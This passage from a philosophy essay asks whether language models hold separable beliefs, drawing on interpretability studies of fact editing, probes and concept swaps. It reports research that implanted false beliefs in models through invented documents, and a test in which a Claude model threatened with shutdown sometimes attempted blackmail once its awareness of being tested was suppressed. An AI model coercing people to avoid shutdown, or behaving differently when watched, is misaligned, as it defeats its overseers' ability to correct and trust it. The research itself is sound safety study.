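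These conditions concern a model at one time, and a state could meet them without being the sort of state that Ramsey and colleagues thought our belief reports assume. We also have to check whether we can change the state without changing others, whether we can say which proposition it represents, whether it lasts when nothing is using it, and whether it can be active in one episode and idle in another.

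The Othello results support positive answers to the first two questions. The researchers could change the network's state for one square, and "there is a black disc on e4" is a complete proposition. But the states don't last, because the network recomputes them from each list of moves. The answer to the fourth question is probably yes. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so changing a disc in a far corner should often make no difference to the next move.

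### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

To find a lasting belief, we have to look at the weights. In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to find where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps.

1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and record its activations.
2. Run it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer answers "Paris".
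3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore some of the recorded activations, and see which ones bring "Paris" back.

The last layer mattered most, as expected for the layer just before the output, followed by certain activations in a middle layer. The researchers then changed the weights in that middle layer so that the model would answer "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, although nobody had trained it on travel advice.

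Chalmers reports that such edits are fragile. After an edit, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead the model to "the Eiffel Tower", and the method handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. If a model has one record linking the tower to its city and another linking the city to its tower, an edit can change one without the other, but neither is the belief that the tower is in Paris. The states in such a model may be too finely divided to match our beliefs, whereas Ramsey and colleagues worried that a network's states would be too mixed together.

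The tracing is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model stores the information at the named location. Restoring an activation shows that the information passed through that point on this run, but the model may store it elsewhere. An edit at the named location can succeed by adding a strong new association that overrides the old one, wherever the old one is stored.

### From concepts to propositions

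Researchers have been better at finding concepts than propositions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a very large set. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied autoencoders to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though the researchers relied on Claude for much of the interpretation. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. Other bridges could also activate this unit, so it did not match the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge exactly.

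A list of active concepts doesn't identify a proposition, as Chalmers's example of killing and sparing people showed. The prompt "Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru" activates the same concepts as "Greg lives in Peru and Ana lives in Italy". Having one unit for each proposition would solve this problem, but it would be very wasteful. With 10,000 people and 200 countries, a network would need two million units to represent who lives where, even though those propositions combine only 10,200 names.

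Feng and colleagues found a more efficient method in 2024. They trained one probe to detect names and another to detect countries, then used a third to identify which name belonged with which country. The third probe relied on an earlier finding that when a model represents two things as belonging together, their activations share values in a particular subspace, a limited set of directions in activation space. In our example, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" would share one set of values, and those for "Ana" and "Peru" would share another.

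This partly answers Williams and colleagues, who asked how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. It is also the result closest to Fodor's view, since the proposition has parts and the way they combine matters. But the probes covered only a few kinds of proposition, all about what the model had just read. They don't show whether the model believes that Greg lives in Italy or is only following a story. Chalmers makes the same complaint about autoencoders, which haven't clearly separated a model's goals from its beliefs.

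### Putting a false belief into a model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, started from the other end. They gave models false beliefs and checked whether these behaved like beliefs that models acquire in ordinary training. They used 24 false claims, in four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
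- false but conceivable events that the training data contradicted
- technical errors that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth and not a quarter

They tried three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was to use the most convincing of 20 prompts. The second was to edit the model's weights with AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same general kind as Meng and colleagues'. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

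One false claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompts and invented documents led the model to apply most of the false claims in tasks like these, but direct editing mostly failed.

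The researchers then challenged the beliefs. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. The document-trained models held less firmly to the most absurd claims. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, longer reasoning hardly changed the beliefs.

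The failure of direct editing doesn't show that models have no separate states for single propositions, because AlphaEdit had to change more than one proposition. The researchers implanted each claim as part of a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, and had to break this description into single sentences for AlphaEdit. Training on the documents succeeded by changing a whole group of related beliefs at once. Henry's belief about his car keys similarly depended on other beliefs. The researchers also needed the web pages and a tag at the start of each invented document, because without them the trained model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

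### What a truth probe detects

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to statements about the implanted claims. Whether the models had been prompted or trained on documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the most absurd claims.

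This complicates using such a probe to detect belief, because the prompted models retracted many of the same claims when challenged. The probe may respond to whatever the model is treating as true in the current conversation, and if so, it can't distinguish belief from supposition.

A stricter test gave different results. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had left alone. They trained a probe on 59 of these topics to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed the ones implanted through documents about events after the cutoff, and three of the five about earlier events.

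Slocum and colleagues are right to warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief. Their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected this. The probe also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit with the model treating some of the claims as suppositions.

The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. We could describe this as a belief that is active in one episode and idle in another. The model may instead have kept its old belief in the inverse square law alongside the new one and used whichever the prompt elicited, much as the Smallville agent's file can contain both a statement that the café is closed and a statement that it is open.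 We can't tell which description is right because nobody located either belief.

These beliefs last because they are in the weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get a similar effect for claims that stay in the prompt, by training a model on documents that agreed with whatever claim its prompt contained. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated push-back the model abandoned the resulting beliefs more easily than beliefs trained into the weights one claim at a time.

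### Swapping a spider for an ant

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports on active states rather than lasting ones. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something with the same function in Claude models and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

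They began by measuring how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model goes on to write. For layer ℓ they calculated

*J*_ℓ = the average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ,

where *h*_ℓ is the activation vector at that layer and *h*_final is the vector at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. They averaged over a thousand prompts, so that the result would reflect the model's general tendencies and not its use of a word in one context. From *J*_ℓ they derived a direction in activation space for each word in the model's vocabulary. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, some of which are only parts of words.) An activation that lies far along the "spider" direction makes the model more disposed to say "spider" if an occasion arises.

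When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction is active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activations lay along "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

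To test whether the "ant" direction simply contains some of the answer "6", the researchers swapped the answers themselves, and found that these swaps took effect later in the network than swaps of the animals. They also tried the same swap on several questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In a wider set of such tests, with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. The swaps often failed, but a state that contained only one ready-made answer couldn't have produced the right answers to different questions.

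The experiment most relevant to Clouseau used short passages whose language the model had to recognize for itself. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
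| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, when a French sentence is in the middle | Yes | Yes |

The "Spanish" direction was active at similar rates in all four tasks, but it affected only the first two. The results were similar across eight passages. This is clear evidence of a state that is present in every episode but affects only some of them. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether a particular state in their network had an effect in a given episode.

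But the model must have used the information that the passage was in Spanish to continue it in Spanish, and the swap didn't change whatever carried that information. So one vehicle was idle while another, with much the same content, was in use. By contrast, when Clouseau ignores what he knows about the hotel, we suppose that the belief plays no part in any form. The model had an idle belief only if we count beliefs by their vehicles, because if we count them by their contents, its belief about the language was active in all four tasks.

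### Did it refuse because it thought it was being tested?

The Anthropic researchers also studied a case where a model has two reasons for the same action, like Alice with her e-mail and her assistant. Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learns from e-mails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71 per cent of them it remarked that the situation was a test. It could have refrained because it recognized a test, because it thought blackmail was wrong, or for both reasons.

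The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and other words related to tests. The model then mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, so recognizing the test had affected its behavior in some cases. In most of the other runs it still refused, saying that blackmail is wrong.

Stich's objection to Clark applies to the remaining cases. The model refused without the thought of a test, but this doesn't show that the thought had no effect when it was present, since the moral reason may have taken over only once that thought was gone. To settle this, we would have to trace how the refusal came about in a single run. That experiment is at least possible on a network, though it was not on Clouseau.

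The removed directions also stand for words rather than propositions. In other scenarios, the "fake" direction was active when a model was about to invent a software bug and when it read fabricated search results. The direction alone doesn't distinguish "This situation is fake" from "I will add something fake", so the researchers had to work out which was meant from the context.

### How separate the states are

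| Finding | Separable? | Interpretable? | Lasting? | Active in one episode, idle in another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello squares | Yes | As propositions | No | Probably |
| Edited Eiffel Tower fact | Into pieces smaller than the belief | Roughly | Yes | Unknown |
| Names bound to countries | Partly | As propositions | No | Unknown |
| Autoencoder units | Often | Mostly as concepts | No | Unknown |
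| Claims implanted through documents | Only in groups | As propositions | Yes | Perhaps |
| Word directions in Claude | Often | As concepts | No | Yes, counted by vehicles |

No row has a clear "yes" for a complete proposition in every column. The states that researchers can change most precisely are activations, which vanish when the conversation ends. The beliefs that last are in the weights, where researchers can add them but have had much less success in saying which weights carry which belief. (The directions and autoencoder units are themselves fixed by training, but a fixed direction for "Paris" is at most a lasting ability to represent Paris, not a lasting belief about it.)

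This division weakens the case for separate beliefs less than it may seem to. Fodor's followers already distinguish beliefs in use from stored beliefs, and Clouseau's case depends on which stored belief he used. An experimenter could similarly test a model by implanting two false claims, each sufficient for the same conclusion, and looking for the active state that leads to the conclusion on a particular run. Suppose that blocking the active state for one claim always prevented the conclusion on some runs and never did on others, while the other claim stayed available throughout. That would be good evidence that the model can use one stored belief without the other.

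### When a search finds nothing

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their network might store beliefs in a code that nobody had noticed. The Anthropic paper shows how easily this can happen. The researchers gave Claude passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. When the model continued a passage, it broke the new lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared among the active word directions. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and number words became active at twenty positions in the same prompt. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. Anyone who had checked the word directions only during the first task would have concluded that the model had no state for line width.

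The word directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, so the rest could include states that this method can't detect. The researchers got poor results when they swapped numbers in the France and China experiment. They suggested that the model may do simple arithmetic elsewhere, or that its states for small numbers may not line up with the directions for number words. Truth probes can also miss states if they are in the wrong place. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth could differ between positive and negative statements about cities, and that more complicated sentences needed probes at later layers.

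If we allow complicated enough maps, we can find almost any state in almost any network, so looking harder doesn't solve the problem by itself. A search can fail only if we limit the kinds of map it uses. If it does fail, we have learned that the network has no state of the kind we looked for in the places where we looked.

How much this should change our minds depends on how often the method finds states that are there. Suppose we think at the outset that there is an even chance that a model has a separate state for the Eiffel Tower's location, and that our method never reports a state that doesn't exist. If it finds 90 per cent of the states that do exist, a failed search lowers the chance to

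(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent.

If it finds only 30 per cent of them, the chance is still about 41 per cent. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for this rate in the case of standing beliefs. Researchers can estimate it using implanted claims, because they know they have put something there to find. But the estimate could be too high if invented documents leave traces that ordinary training doesn't, as the stricter truth probes suggest they may.
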